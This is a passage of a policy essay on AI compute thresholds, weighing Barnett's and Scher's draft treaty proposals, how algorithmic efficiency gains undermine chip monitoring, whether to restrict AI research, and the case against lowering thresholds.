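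Developers could also split a large run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips might be enough, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. They suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. The slow outside connection would be fast enough for a finished model to answer users but too slow for efficient training with chips elsewhere. This would make distributed training harder without lowering the FLOP threshold.

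In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how reversible each one is. He rates continued algorithmic progress "Almost Impossible" to reverse, but thinks states could recover if someone defeated the monitoring of chips. The ratings are his own judgement, and he works at MIRI and co-wrote the treaty draft. Still, his rating of algorithmic progress is reasonable, because governments can find and confiscate chips but can't make researchers forget a method that thousands of people have read about.

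According to Barnett, governments can respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the threshold for monitored clusters, as long as they know that the compute requirement has fallen, but a lower threshold has no effect on small clusters that nobody monitors. He thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Governments may not know when they are close to that point. Barnett notes that nobody can say in advance how capable a model will be or how much untracked hardware is too much, so he recommends acting early. His recommendations include limiting how many AI chips small buyers can purchase directly and steering those buyers towards rented computing in large data centres. This would keep more hardware where inspectors could find it and make the hardware floor less of a problem, even if methods kept improving.

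A lower threshold also applies only to future runs. If a developer trains a dangerous model below the old threshold, lowering it afterwards doesn't remove the model. Barnett points out that nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone, and that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more to train. An index that lags by a year may therefore let a developer train a dangerous model that regulators can't be sure of removing later.

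### Slowing algorithmic progress

If efficiency gains determine when thresholds fail, slowing those gains would delay the failure. Researchers need compute for experiments, so limiting compute might slow the gains without directly controlling research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on past inventions.

He catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models behind them. For each, he read the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for every model trained in its experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Those for FlashAttention, a faster way of computing how tokens relate to one another, took 6 × 10^20. Nine of the 36 took almost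 no FLOP because they were quicker ways of doing the same mathematics. These can still need many chips, since a method for spreading a model across a large cluster has to be run on a large cluster.

Barnett then asked how many of these inventions would have been possible under strict limits on either total compute or hardware. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about the same share with only eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

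These are caps on all the compute a researcher may use in some period, which is much tighter than a limit on each training run. Under the draft treaty, anyone could do any number of runs below 10^22 FLOP on up to 16 H100s without approval. At least half of the catalogued inventions could therefore have been made on unmonitored hardware.

The study could err in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research took more compute than Barnett counted. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and might find methods suited to small models. Barnett covered only pre-training and two families of open models, so he had no data on the methods used by companies with closed models.

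Half of the inventions may not account for half of the gain, either. As a rough illustration, if the inventions contributed equally on a logarithmic scale and nobody found replacements for the missing half, a gain of 10× a year would fall to about 3.2×, and every time listed in the hardware table would double. But if the Transformer accounted for most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests, these caps would have prevented very little of it, because the Transformer experiments were small enough to fit under both.

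The limits may matter more in future. Among inventions that took a meaningful amount of compute, total compute use grew about 2.5× a year. If the trends continue, a typical invention in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level could then slow progress. But the trends reflect what researchers used when compute was plentiful, and they may have needed far less.

Scher and colleagues therefore add direct restrictions on research. The draft would cover work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient or more capable, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A dedicated division would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, publishing or teaching the banned research. The approved list of training methods would help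 with enforcement, since an unfamiliar method in a declared run would suggest a violation.

To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, though around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They cite as precedents the secrecy rules for nuclear research in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and an international centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

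Nuclear controls are an imperfect precedent because restrictions on nuclear research began while a few governments held most of the knowledge, whereas AI companies and universities have published many of their methods. An enrichment plant is also much easier to find than eight graphics chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small project might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may refuse to open classified programmes.

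Deciding which research the ban covers would also be hard. The draft exempts research for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but a better optimizer reduces the compute needed to train both medical and general models. Officials could avoid stopping a lot of ordinary computer science by interpreting the ban narrowly, but then many of the gains that erode thresholds would continue.

A state that tracks researchers and controls what they publish could also use those powers against critics. American courts have never settled whether secrecy rules for privately developed nuclear information violate free speech. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that unchecked development would concentrate far more power, because one company or government could control a superintelligence. That argument depends on superintelligence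 being close, while the loss of academic freedom would be immediate.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether a cap could hold without research limits. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This is right if the dangerous capability is just beyond the cap. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a capability that needs twice the permitted compute falls under the cap in less than four months, while one that needs 100 times as much takes two years. Forethought estimates much slower progress when compute is capped, with efficiency doubling every 13 months. At that rate, one H100 could match a run of 10^25 FLOP after about ten years, compared with six at 3× a year. A worldwide cap might therefore hold for a while without restrictions on research.

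AI systems that do research would weaken both approaches. Interviews and employment records can't reveal what software is doing, and such systems could search for more efficient methods on permitted hardware. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before AI can automate AI research, and to track progress towards that point through mandatory reporting and audits.

### The case for not lowering the threshold

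Other researchers reject lowering thresholds altogether. A falling threshold would increase regulators' workload, while tying the threshold to the largest training run, the alternative that Kumar and Manning describe, would keep it steady. Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 above 10^24 in the middle of that year. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would therefore have roughly doubled or tripled the number of covered models, before counting the many less prominent ones that such databases miss.

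A changing threshold also makes planning harder. A developer may start a training run below the threshold and finish it above a new, lower one, unless the law applies the threshold in force when training began. Frequent corrections could make regulators look unsure, and opponents would use that to argue against having any threshold. A published schedule avoids both problems, but it commits lawmakers to an assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody can measure well.

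Hooker's criticism supports the same position for a different reason. If training compute is a poor sign of danger, a lower threshold covers many weak models along with the efficient ones and is no better at identifying the dangerous ones.

These objections are persuasive for a law such as the EU AI Act, where the definition of systemic risk moves with the frontier and the Commission can designate efficient models. They are weaker for the American state laws, which set a fixed standard of catastrophic harm and give regulators no power to designate models. They don't apply to the draft treaty, because a ban has to stop a dangerous training run before there is a model to test. The treaty's supporters therefore need a threshold that keeps falling, but lowering it stops working once a dangerous run fits on chips that nobody monitors.
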